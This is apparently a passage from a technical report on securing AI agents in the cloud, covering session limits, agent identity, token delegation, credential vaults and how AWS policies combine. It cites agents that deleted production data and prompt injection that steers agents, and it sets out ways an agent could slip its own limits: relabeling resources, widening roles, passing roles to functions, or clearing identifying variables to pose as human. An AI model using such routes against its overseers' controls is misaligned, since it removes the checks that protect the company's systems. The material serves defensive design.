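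The first statement limits deletion to the 8 test disks, and the second stops the credential from staying valid when nobody needs it. The table shows when the session would end if the work normally takes 20 minutes.

| What happens | Condition that ends the session | Session ends after |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes at minute 20 | Task complete | 20 minutes |
| The agent crashes after a request at minute 20 | 10 minutes with no request and no job | 30 minutes |
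| The agent waits for a job that never finishes | 60 minutes in total | 60 minutes |
| The agent repeats a failing query once a minute | 60 minutes in total | 60 minutes |
| An administrator disables the owner's account at minute 5 | Owner's account disabled | 5 minutes |

The condition about a running job covers cases where an agent has to wait. For example, if an agent backs up a disk before deleting it and the backup takes 15 minutes, the agent has nothing to send during that time.

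### Silence and activity

An agent can also be silent because it is waiting for a person. Suppose it asks a colleague at minute 12 whether disk 5 is still in use. The session ends at minute 22 with the task unfinished, and the colleague replies at minute 27. The company could allow 30 minutes of silence, but then a crashed agent's credential would stay valid for 30 minutes instead of 10. No setting is right for both cases, because neither a waiting agent nor a crashed one sends requests, so the cloud cannot distinguish them.

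Inactivity limits were designed for a person at a keyboard. Continued requests meant someone was probably there, but a pause might mean the person had walked away and left the session open to anyone passing by. An agent can keep sending requests when nobody is present. The agent at PocketOS was active when it did its damage, and the agent in the fourth row of the table could repeat its query all night without an inactivity limit alone ever ending the session.

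A company that uses only an inactivity limit is therefore protected only when the agent is idle, which is the least dangerous situation. Most of the protection has to come from the limit on total time, but that limit cuts off runs that are nearly finished as well as ones that are stuck.

"Task complete" is more precise, but someone or something has to decide when it is true. If the agent makes that decision, it controls when its own access ends, and an agent that fails to recognize that it has finished will keep its access. For the disk task, an ordinary program can check the list of 8 disks. A request to "reduce our storage costs" has no such list and no obvious end, so the company would have to fall back on the time limit.

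The condition on the owner's account follows from the idea that the agent has no authority except the owner's. It takes effect only once the company acts on the owner's departure. AC-2 requires the organization to notify the account manager within a period it chooses. If that period is a day, a 60-minute session will end long before the deadline, so the condition matters more for agents that run for weeks.

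### NIST's work on agents

NIST could settle some of these questions without changing the catalogue, by publishing an overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls for one type of system, modifies them where the risks differ, adds guidance, and can fill in values the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could, for example, recommend conditions for ending a session under AC-12 and state whether an agent can be a session owner.

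NIST proposed such overlays in a concept paper on August 14, 2025. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that they would cover five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST planned to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and said that using the overlays would be voluntary.

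NIST's schedule for the overlays has slipped. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlined a series of five reports, numbered IR 8605. Drafts of the first two, an overview and the overlay for predictive AI, were due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The last report, IR 8605D, covers both single agents and groups of agents. NIST expected to finish the series in 2027. But when NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, 2026, the newest overlay text there was still the January outline on predictive AI.

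That update also changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS. An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The five use cases did not change, and NIST's earlier documents keep their old titles, so both names are in use.

In a second effort, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project in February 2026 on how companies can identify agents and authorize what they do. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the NCCoE asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. It also asks whether an agent's identity should last or exist only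 for one task, and whether policies can change while the agent is working.

The concept paper limits the first phase of the project to agents inside an enterprise and excludes agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and in October NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, which also cover consumer uses. The center now plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, and its final product will be a practice guide.

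The third effort is by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed to fit the executive order. In a Federal Register notice (2026) on January 8, CAISI asked for examples and recommendations on the security of agents, with a deadline of March 9. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI published in May as AI 800-5, found wide agreement on three points: agents bring new security threats, worry about those threats is holding back adoption, and established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help organizations share information, and promote standards.

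The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, did its own analysis of the same filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that the most common recommendation was to combine least privilege, isolation of the agent from other systems, and governance while it runs. Some filings cite attacks that adapt to a model's defenses and get past them more than 90% of the time, and conclude that a model's refusal cannot count as a control. That supports AC-6's approach, which doesn't depend on what the model decides. However, the filings are a poor guide to how well these measures work in practice, because many come from companies that sell identity or security products.

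In 2025, the research organization MITRE published SAFE-AI, a framework that matches known threats to AI systems with controls in SP 800-53. Many of the threats come from ATLAS, MITRE's own catalogue of attacks. A security team can use SAFE-AI to find which controls apply to a threat such as poisoned training data. It is less helpful for an agent that deletes the wrong disk by mistake, because ATLAS describes what attackers do.

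### Are new controls necessary?

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies are mostly repeating old mistakes. People share their own passwords with agents, give them keys that never expire, and grant them far more access than they need. Security staff have fought these habits for decades. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that agents make the consequences worse and that some standards have to evolve, but point out that companies can already issue credentials that are short-lived, narrow and valid for only one service.

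The incidents largely support them. AC-6 would have ruled out a token for managing domains that could also delete a database, and IA-5(7) would have kept that token out of a readable file. AC-6 also covers the agents' access to production at Replit and DataTalks.Club. AC-3(2) would have required a second person's approval at AWS. IA-13(3) would have made Salesloft decide how long its refresh tokens should last. All of these controls apply as written. However, the incidents all became public because somebody had left access too broad, so they are bound to make the existing controls look sufficient.

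Several readers disagreed in the comments under the post. One wrote that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". Another observed that a company grants authorization at one moment, and the agent then changes tools, delegates work or finds another path to its goal. Each step may be authorized even though nobody agreed to the resulting course of action. Some commenters were promoting their own products, but the objection is still valid. For example, the disk agent could delete test disk 5 while a colleague is using it and still comply with the full AC-6 statement above.

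The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, took this view further in its response to CAISI, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The think tank argues that access control leaves a risk that can be addressed only while the agent is running, and that CAISI should treat oversight as a separate technical layer. It suggests measuring how far an agent has moved from its original purpose and setting a "risk budget" that limits the total harm the agent could do over a long run.

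Part of this would fit into the existing catalogue. A risk budget for the disk agent might be three deletions, after which a person has to review the results. The company could write "after three deletions" into the blank in AC-12, which accepts any trigger event. A measure of the agent's drift from its purpose could go into the same blank, but somebody would first have to invent one that works, since the catalogue cannot supply it.

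On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate agents. They include least privilege and a means of stopping an agent quickly, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. They also introduce the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The system is the source of the harm in such an incident, rather than the target as in the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that obeys an injected instruction does not count, because the agencies regard it as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker.

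Responders to an ordinary intrusion can disconnect the affected machine, but this may not stop an agent that has access to several tools and services. A report on a workshop that NIST held in May, with more than 400 participants, raises this problem and lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and to write guidance for incidents with autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

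The two sides disagree less than it seems, since neither proposes dropping AC-6 or AC-12. Fisher and Galluzzo themselves warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more. For a company that has given its agent an administrator's key, the existing controls are the place to start, and they would remove most of the danger. For a company that has already limited its agent to 8 test disks, the remaining problem is that SP 800-53 has no control that checks whether anyone wanted disk 5 deleted.

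## Should an agent use its own identity or its user's?

An investigator trying to find out whether anyone wanted disk 5 deleted needs to know at least which agent deleted it and who set the agent to work. The identity the agent uses determines whether the logs contain both names. Suppose Dana, an engineer who looks after all 40 disks, asks the agent to delete the unused test disks. The agent can borrow Dana's credentials, share a service account with other software, use its own identity alone, or use its own identity and name Dana as the person it is acting for.

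### Borrowing the user's credentials

Borrowing the user's identity takes the least work, because a coding agent on a laptop uses whatever credentials its owner has configured. A post on the AWS security blog warns that developers often choose their administrator role, or even a production role. Companies make these roles broad because they trust the developer to judge when to delete something. An agent using such a role has the same permissions but lacks the developer's judgment, so it can delete all 40 disks.

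Since June 2026, AWS has let a company's own application look up a signed-in user's accounts and roles and obtain temporary credentials for them. Until these credentials expire, they carry the permissions of the user's role.

The logs record the agent's actions under Dana's name. To be sure of stopping the agent, an administrator also has to end Dana's own sessions, perhaps when she is needed to repair the damage. An agent that signs in to AWS's MCP server through OAuth is easier to stop because administrators can revoke its token separately, according to Note's *OAuth support for the AWS MCP Server*, but revoking the token doesn't disable other credentials on her laptop.

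### Sharing a service account

A service account is an identity for software instead of a person. Suppose the disk agent shares one with a backup script and a second agent that deletes old production disks after moving their data. The account needs the permissions of all three, so the disk agent can again delete all 40 disks, although its task never requires it.

The logs record only the shared account. AWS gives the example of a role called BusinessAnalytics, where finding the user behind a request takes extra work. Since 2021, AWS has offered a partial remedy called source identity, a label that records the original user and stays in the logs even when one role takes on another. It helps only if someone sets it at the start.

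Disabling the account stops the disk agent, but it also stops the backups. An administrator who knows this may hesitate.

### An identity of the agent's own

The company can instead create a role for the disk agent alone, with access to only the 8 test disks. The agent's actions then appear in the logs under its own name, and an administrator can disable it without affecting anyone else. An agent often needs several kinds of credential, such as an AWS role, OAuth tokens for outside services and keys for other tools. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes a single identity across all of them, so a company has one name to look up.

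But anyone who can talk to the agent can now use its permissions. An intern who isn't allowed to delete disks could ask the agent to delete the test disks, and the cloud would allow it. The logs would not show that the intern had asked.

A separate identity suits an agent that runs on a schedule and has no user. Someone must still be accountable for the agent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to name the people responsible for their agents, Observer reports.

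Every new identity must also be reviewed and eventually removed. In a survey published in April 2026 by the training organization SANS, 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to software, according to ITPro. Identities that last only until an agent run ends would add less review and removal work than hundreds of permanent ones.

### Acting for a named user

In the remaining arrangement, the agent has its own role and also presents proof that Dana asked for the work. The service that manages the disks checks both. If *U* is the set of disks the user may delete and *A* the set the agent may delete, the agent can delete only the disks in both sets:

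*U* ∩ *A*

For Dana, these are the 8 test disks. For the intern, there are none, so the intern cannot use the agent to get around their own permissions.

AWS demonstrated this with an agent that answers questions about customers for both sales and finance staff, as described in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026). Employees sign in, and their tokens state their department. Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, checks the token before the request reaches the agent and can pass the information on. The database then returns only records for that department, so a salesperson's agent cannot get invoices even if it reads an injected instruction to fetch them.

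The protection depends on whether the service the agent calls checks the user. If it does, the service's limit holds even when the agent's own role is too broad, according to AWS guidance. For one type of document collection in the demonstration, the application filters the documents by department instead, and AWS recommends separate collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

NIST also argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. It sees a particular need for this in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to later deny a transaction. If the agent used Dana's credentials, she could blame it for something she did herself, and the logs might not show which of them acted.

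| Arrangement | Disks the agent can delete | Name in the logs | What to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's credentials | 40 | Dana | Dana's sessions |
| Shared service account | 40 | The shared account | The account and everything that uses it |
| Its own identity | 8, whoever asks | The agent | The agent's role |
| Its own identity, acting for a named user | 8 for Dana, 0 for the intern | The agent and the user | The agent's role, or only its authority to act for Dana |

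When a person starts the task, the last of the four arrangements is the best, but it also takes the most work because every service involved has to support tokens that identify two parties.

### Telling agent from human in the logs

Companies that let agents use a person's credentials can still recover some of the missing information. When a request goes through an MCP server that AWS runs, the log record names Dana's role and session as usual, but three other fields contain the server's name. AWS counts these requests as data events, which its logging service records only if an administrator has turned on data event logging. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add a label itself, and can trust the label only if nobody has altered the server's code.

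Steele obtained a more detailed record for agents on laptops. His sample record lists the user (aidan), the agent (Amp), the agent's conversation and the laptop's serial number. An investigator could start from a missing storage bucket and find the conversation in which the agent decided to delete it.

Steele's sign-in program looks for the agent's identifying number in environment variables. A recent macOS feature lets the company's server verify that the request came from an unaltered copy of the program, but not that the variables are accurate. Steele concedes that a malicious agent could clear them and pass for a human, and a person could presumably add them and pass for an agent. He intends the tool to improve operations more than security, and says that AI wrote all the code and that he has not reviewed it closely. If the agent has its own role, the logs do not depend on this kind of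 detection.

### Authentication without a human present

Dana logs in with a password and her phone, but an agent that starts at 3 a.m. has nobody to log in for it. The easy solution is to store a secret in a file. The agent at PocketOS found its token in a file like this.

A program can instead prove where it is running. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, is usually put to work in these steps:

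1. The cloud provider signs a document that describes the machine, and an identity server checks the signature.
2. A helper on the machine inspects the program that wants an identity, for example to see which container it runs in.
3. The identity server compares this evidence with rules that an administrator has written. If they match, it issues a short-lived signed credential with a name such as spiffe://example.com/disk-agent.
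4. The program presents the credential to a service, or exchanges it for another credential that the service accepts.

The credential is either a certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text that lists facts about its holder. AWS exchanges SPIFFE certificates for role credentials, according to Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation*. SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token* explains the reverse exchange, in which a program with an AWS role gets a short-lived JWT that states its account, organization and region, and uses it as evidence for a SPIFFE identity. Programs can also use these AWS tokens to sign in to other clouds and outside services, so they do not need a long-term secret for each one.

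This meets most of IA-9's requirements for how services identify themselves to one another. But the evidence covers only the program and the machine. An agent that has read an injected instruction still passes every check, because its program has not changed and it is running on the expected machine.

### Tokens tied to a key

Most OAuth tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so the thieves in the Drift case could use them from their own machines. To prevent this, the server that issues a token can tie it to a key. The agent's program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the type of request, the address and the time. The service accepts the token only if the signature matches the fingerprint, so a copy of the token is useless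 without the key. RFC 9449 defines this method, called DPoP. Under an older standard, RFC 8705, the program proves it has the key when it opens the connection.

AWS requests have some of the same protection, because the sender signs each one. The signature covers a digest of the request's contents, as Zuplo's *AWS IAM (SigV4) authentication for MCP servers* explains, so someone who intercepts a request to list disks cannot change it into a request to delete them. But an AWS credential includes the secret used to sign requests, so a thief who copies the whole credential from a laptop can sign new ones from anywhere.

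The private key must therefore be stored where a thief cannot copy it. Steele keeps the key for his sign-in program in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a separate part of the hardware. AgentCore can prove its identity to a company's sign-in system with a private key that stays inside AWS's key management service, according to HKU SPACE's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*. The sign-in system holds only the public key, so nobody can steal a shared secret from it.

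Key-bound tokens would have stopped the Drift thieves only if Drift had kept the keys out of their reach, since the thieves were already inside the environment that held the tokens. Key-bound tokens also don't protect against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent signs the harmful request itself.

### A token that names two parties

An agent that acts for Dana needs a credential that says so. The standard way to obtain one is OAuth token exchange, which RFC 8693 defined in 2020. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents Dana and another that represents itself, and states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there. If the server's rules allow this agent to act for Dana, it returns a new token. The central part might look like this:

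```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://disks.example.com",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "disk-agent" },
  "scope": "disks:list disks:delete-test",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796466000
}
```

The "sub" field names Dana, whose authority the agent is using, and "act" names the agent. Only the service in "aud" should accept the token, and only for the operations in "scope". The last two numbers are times 1,200 seconds apart, so the token lasts for the 20 minutes of the task.

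RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the token has no "act" claim and the agent looks exactly like Dana. A company that wants both names in its logs has to require delegation.

AWS passes on similar information within its own services. Its *Trusted identity propagation overview* describes an "identity context" that identifies the requester, the service the request is for, and the level of access it covers. The receiving service uses this context to decide whether to allow the request, and administrators can later see in the logs who used which data.

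### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the disk agent asks a second agent to find out which disks are in use. The second agent needs to list disks but not to delete them, so the disk agent exchanges its token for one with only "disks:list" in its scope. If the second agent then reads a malicious comment telling it to delete everything, the disk service refuses. In general, each agent should pass on at most the permissions it received. If *P*₁ is what the first agent may do for Dana, *P*₂ what the second may do, and so on, then

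*P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃

RFC 8693 allows but does not require this. A token can record the whole delegation chain in nested "act" fields, with the current agent outermost. However, the standard directs services to base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information only.

Handing a task to another agent can undo a limit that the company set. Suppose the disk agent, which may delete only the 8 test disks, hands a deletion to a cleanup agent whose role covers all 40 disks, as do Dana's own permissions. A service that checks only Dana's and the cleanup agent's permissions will find that both may delete a production disk. The limit of 8 holds only if the authorization server wrote it into the new token's scope.

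For this reason, NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* calls delegation over several steps the hard problem. OAuth works well when one party acts for another, but once a second agent calls a third, responsibility and permissions can become separated. The article recommends an explicit policy for such chains. For the disk task, the policy could simply forbid the agent to pass on its permission to delete.

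### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, so that a thief who has one still lacks the other. If an agent stores the password together with the secret that generates the phone's codes, a thief who finds one has probably found the other. For software, a closer equivalent is a key stored in hardware combined with evidence of where the program runs. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public what strong authentication means for an agent, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware or software.

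AWS records whether a session began with multi-factor login. If the agent borrows Dana's session, a positive entry shows that she confirmed her login that morning, not that she was present when the agent deleted the disk.

As with IA-11, re-authentication is most useful when the request goes to a person. The agent could list the disks by itself, then wait for Dana to confirm the deletion with her fingerprint. Steele suggests using Apple's Touch ID this way for sensitive roles. The fingerprint proves that Dana was present, as Grigorev was when he approved "terraform destroy", but not that she understood what she was approving.

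An agent that runs overnight cannot wait for someone to scan a fingerprint. AWS's MCP server therefore also lets developers authorize agents without a browser or a person present, according to Note. Such an agent needs narrower permissions than one that Dana supervises, because nobody will be there to refuse its requests.

### Keeping the credential out of the model's context

If Dana pastes a key into the prompt, the agent can use it immediately, but the key also becomes part of the text the model processes. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, code it writes and error messages. These places are designed to keep text and make it easy to find. An attacker may only need to inject an instruction to repeat the key, and telling the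 model to keep it secret is not a dependable defense.

A credential broker keeps the secret away from the model and supplies it only when a request needs it. The model writes a call that names a connection, such as "disks", and describes the request. The broker, which the model does not control, checks that the request is going to the right address, attaches the credential and sends it. The model sees only the response. The program that signs requests for AWS's MCP server works similarly.

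Keeping the key out of the prompt is not enough if the agent's code can fetch it from elsewhere. In an earlier version of AgentCore, a single prompt could expose an agent's temporary credentials, and an overly broad default role worsened the consequences, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*.

### The vault experiment

Kenney and colleagues tested one such broker, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes it. They ran code in the isolated environment where Corvic's agents execute their programs, and wrote down the expected result of each test beforehand.

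Each of the two experiments used one connection, one to GitHub and the other to FRED, a service for economic data. The code looked for credentials in its settings, in 12 places where programs commonly store them, and at the internal addresses where cloud machines can obtain them. It also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive. The GitHub credential would have appeared in the replies if the vault had attached it to those requests.

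All 16 tests gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it held no credential. This showed that the environment had network access, without which it would also have leaked nothing. None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognizable secret. The echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's service, which was unrelated, rejected a request because it carried no authentication. The two internal cloud addresses did not respond within 6 seconds.

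The FRED connection didn't work. The vault put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so it returned an error saying the key was missing. This doesn't reduce the count of 16 passes, because the authors scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure. Nothing leaked, but an engineer who runs into this fault under time pressure might well paste the key into the prompt.

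The results are good evidence that this product kept the credential away from ordinary code in this configuration. They are little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because the code ran a fixed list of checks and no manipulated model was trying to get the key out. The authors did not test redirects to other addresses, theft of refresh tokens, or a destination that an attacker had taken over. They also did not verify the vault's encryption or the completeness of its logs. They acknowledge most of these gaps and name a standard prompt-injection benchmark as the most valuable next step. An outside team should run it, given who employs the authors.

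Even a perfect vault leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The authors rated dangers on a scale from 1 to 25, and they lowered their rating for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but their rating for connections with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway handled both domains and disks through the same interface, so a vault that attached the domain token to any request for Railway would also have attached it to the deletion request. The vault would have saved the database only if the agent had no access to that connection while it worked in staging.

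### What the providers offer

AWS presented IAM for Agents on December 1, 2026. In the preview, AWS compares evidence about a running program with a template before issuing the program a short-lived SPIFFE credential, as 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. The preview is free and covers agents in AgentCore and in EKS, AWS's service for running containers. It therefore does not cover agents on an engineer's laptop, where Cursor and Claude Code usually run.

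According to Biometric Update, companies can use the new identities in policies and find them in the logs. But agents with separate identities can still share a role. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent under a broad role keeps that role's access, whatever its identity is called. A company that turns on the preview without changing its policies will get better logs but won't reduce the risk of deletion.

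AWS also released a preview of its IAM Credential Broker on November 29. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the broker connects agents to outside services, including Salesforce, Snowflake, Azure and Google Cloud, and works with a company's existing sign-in system. When an agent acts for a user, it gets only that user's permissions.

The broker stores the original OAuth credentials and gives the agent's program short-lived access tokens. This is weaker separation than in Corvic's vault, where the program never receives a token. With the broker, the developer still has to keep the token out of the model's context. The broker can also hand out API keys, which may last much longer. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* explains how companies can write policies that limit which credentials each agent can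 fetch from AgentCore's own credential store.

A user approves the broker's access once, and the broker then renews the tokens in the background so that a long task can finish without interruption. But if Dana gives her approval on Monday, the broker may still be using it to supply tokens on Friday, after she has forgotten about it.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, gives agents their own entries in Entra, the directory where many companies keep their employees' accounts. Administrators create agent identities from a shared template, called a blueprint, which holds the credentials the agents use to sign in. A company can run many agents of the same kind under separate names in the logs and stop them all by disabling the blueprint. Google Cloud bases its agent identities on SPIFFE and ties the agents' access tokens to a certificate, so a stolen token does not work on its own.

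These systems do not yet work well together. Microsoft says Entra does not accept AWS's role credentials directly, so an agent on AWS needs a signed token from another source before it can use Microsoft's services. Microsoft also says an ordinary AWS server has no built-in way to issue such a token, but the JWTs that AWS now offers to its programs meet this need. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have to govern agents across several clouds as one environment, and that she does not think the industry has fully solved this.

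The ten nonbinding principles in NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) could give the providers a common basis for agent identity. NIST thinks many uses of agents can be managed with the methods people already use to delegate access to digital tools, which suggests that it expects providers to adapt OAuth rather than replace it.

Van der Hout also recommends independent checks when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's environment and the security controls. A company can start in its own account by asking the agent to delete a disposable disk for a user who lacks permission, then checking that the cloud blocks the deletion and whether the logs record both the agent and the user.

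## How does a cloud account limit what an agent can change?

After AWS identifies the principal behind a request, it checks the request against every policy that applies. An administrator may write a policy for the agent's role, a security team may set limits for the whole company, and the program that starts the agent can narrow its permissions for a single session. How AWS combines these policies determines what the agent can change.

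### How AWS combines policies

Four kinds of policy normally apply to an agent that works under a role:

- The role's own policies grant it permissions.
- A permissions boundary, which an administrator attaches to the role, sets the most that the role's own policies can grant.
- A session policy restricts a single session. A program passes it to AWS when it takes on the role.
- Organization policies cover whole AWS accounts. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the principals in an account may do, and a resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone may do to the account's resources, even from outside the company.

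Only the role's own policies grant anything, and the other kinds can only restrict it. Let *R* be the set of requests that the role's policies allow, and *B*, *S* and *O* the sets that the boundary, the session policy and the organization policies allow. If *D* is the set of requests that any of these policies explicitly denies, the agent can make the requests in

(*R* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) − *D*

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* and *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describe these intersections. A permissions boundary or session policy limits permissions only if the company has set one.

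AWS first looks for explicit denials and refuses the request if it finds one (AWS, 2025). Otherwise, it checks whether the organization policies allow the request, then the role's policies, the boundary and the session policy. A request that fails one of these later checks gets an implicit deny, meaning that no policy prohibited it but one that had to allow it did not. The agent gets the same refusal either way, but the difference matters to the administrator because a permission granted elsewhere can sometimes override an implicit deny but never an explicit one.

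By default, AWS refuses every request except those from the root user, the identity it creates along with the account. The root user has full access, so no agent should be able to read its credentials.

### When a resource has its own policy

Some resources, such as storage buckets and stored secrets, can have policies of their own that name the principals allowed to use them. Within one account, it is usually enough if either the role's policy or the resource's policy allows a request. A resource policy can therefore give an agent access that nobody wrote into its role. According to AWS, whether the boundary and the session policy still limit that access depends on how the resource's policy names the agent:

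| The resource's policy names | Do the boundary and session policy still limit the agent? |
|---|---|
| The role | Yes |
| One particular session of the role | No |
| Everyone, on condition that the request comes from the role | No |

Organization policies and explicit denials apply in all three cases.

AWS illustrates the gap with an employee called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs but doesn't mention stored secrets. He can't use the bucket even if a colleague adds him to its policy, but he can read a secret if a colleague adds him to that secret's policy. For an agent, the secret is the greater danger because it may be a credential with wider permissions, like the token at PocketOS. A company that wants a limit to hold regardless of what other people grant later should write it as an explicit denial.

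The rules are stricter for a few resources. A principal can take on a role, or use an encryption key that AWS manages, only if the policy attached to that role or key grants permission. AWS disks don't have their own policies, so the formula holds without exceptions for the disk task.

### The disk task as a set of policies

Suppose all 40 disks are in one AWS account, and each has a label called "env" that states whether it belongs to test or production. AWS calls labels tags and disks volumes. The agent's role can manage every disk:

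```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ec2:DescribeVolumes", "ec2:CreateVolume", "ec2:DeleteVolume"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

When Dana starts the task, the program that launches the agent takes on this role and passes a session policy with two statements:

```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:DescribeVolumes",
    "Resource": "*"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
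    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "test" } }
  }
]
```

The security team has also added a denial to the organization's SCPs, which otherwise allow everything:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/env": "production" } }
}
```

Disk 23 is a production disk, but someone labeled it "Production" with a capital P. The agent now tries to delete disks 5, 17 and 23.

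| Request | Role's policy | Session policy | Organization's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete disk 5, labeled "test" | Allows | Allows | Doesn't deny | Deleted |
| Delete disk 17, labeled "production" | Allows | Doesn't allow | Denies | Refused |
| Delete disk 23, labeled "Production" | Allows | Doesn't allow | Doesn't deny | Refused |

The organization's denial doesn't apply to disk 23 because label values are case-sensitive, as AWS notes in its reference on policy conditions. The session policy still protects the disk, and would also protect a disk with no label, because it allows deletion only for the exact label "test".

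If the launching program doesn't pass a session policy, AWS uses a default one that adds no restriction. The agent could then delete disk 23 as well as the 8 test disks. The security team can protect disk 23 by denying deletion unless the disk's label is "test". In AWS policies, a "not equal" condition also matches when the field is missing, so this rule covers unlabeled disks too.

An SCP applies to everyone in the account, so Dana can't delete production disks either. To retire one, she needs a role that the SCP exempts. Some companies will find this tedious, but retiring a production disk is rare, and the extra step takes little effort.

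The session policy protects the disks only if the agent can't obtain a session without it. On AgentCore, every agent has an execution role, and a company can't narrow that role for a single run. AWS recommends giving the execution role only basic permissions, such as writing logs, and having the agent's program take on another role with a session policy each time it uses a tool. But if the agent can run its own code in the same environment, that code may be able to take on the other role without the session policy. In that case, the limit of 8 disks has to be in the role's own policy or in a boundary.

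If an agent only deletes test disks, the company should write that limit into the agent's role. Session policies are most useful when one role serves many tasks, though someone then has to decide which permissions each task needs.

### How an agent could get around the limits

Both limits in the example depend on the "env" label, so an agent that can edit labels can bypass both by relabeling a production disk before deleting it. Separating permission to edit labels from permission to delete disks, as AC-5 suggests, is complicated because an agent often has a good reason to label resources. For example, the company might want it to mark the disks it has checked.

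A policy can restrict which labels a request may add. Restricting the labels' names is safer than restricting only their values, and AWS also recommends it. For example, the agent could be allowed to write a label called "checked" but not to change "env". If the policy instead let the agent set "env" to "test" but never to "production", the agent could make a disk deletable by labeling it "test".

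Permission to change policies or roles is at least as dangerous. An agent with this permission could widen another role's policy, allow itself to take on that role, and continue without its session policy. It could also edit or remove a boundary. It could not change an SCP from inside the account, because the company manages SCPs from a separate account at the top of the organization.

Some agents need to create roles. For instance, an agent that deploys an application has to give the application a role. Human developers also need to create roles, and AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* explains that boundaries exist to let them do so safely.

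AWS gives an example in which an administrator, María, lets an employee, Zhang, create new users. Zhang's own permissions boundary allows him to create a user only if he attaches a boundary that María has written. Two explicit denials stop him from editing or removing María's boundaries. The same arrangement would work for an agent that creates roles instead of users.

However, Zhang can create a user who has access to storage that he can't access, so AWS points out that María is effectively trusting him with that storage. Likewise, an agent that can create roles has, in effect, all the permissions that the boundary on those roles allows, even if its own role grants fewer.

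An agent can also use a role without taking it on. AWS explains that the permission iam:PassRole lets a principal attach a role to a resource, such as a server or a function (a small program that AWS runs on request), which then acts with that role. If the agent is allowed to create functions and pass them a role that can delete any disk, it can use a function to delete disks. The agent's session policy doesn't limit the function, which runs in its own session. The SCP still applies because the function's role belongs to the same account.

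The next table counts the production disks that the agent could delete under the SCP as the security team first wrote it.

| Extra permission | Limits that still work | Production disks at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Session policy and SCP | 0 |
| Edit the "env" label | None | 32 |
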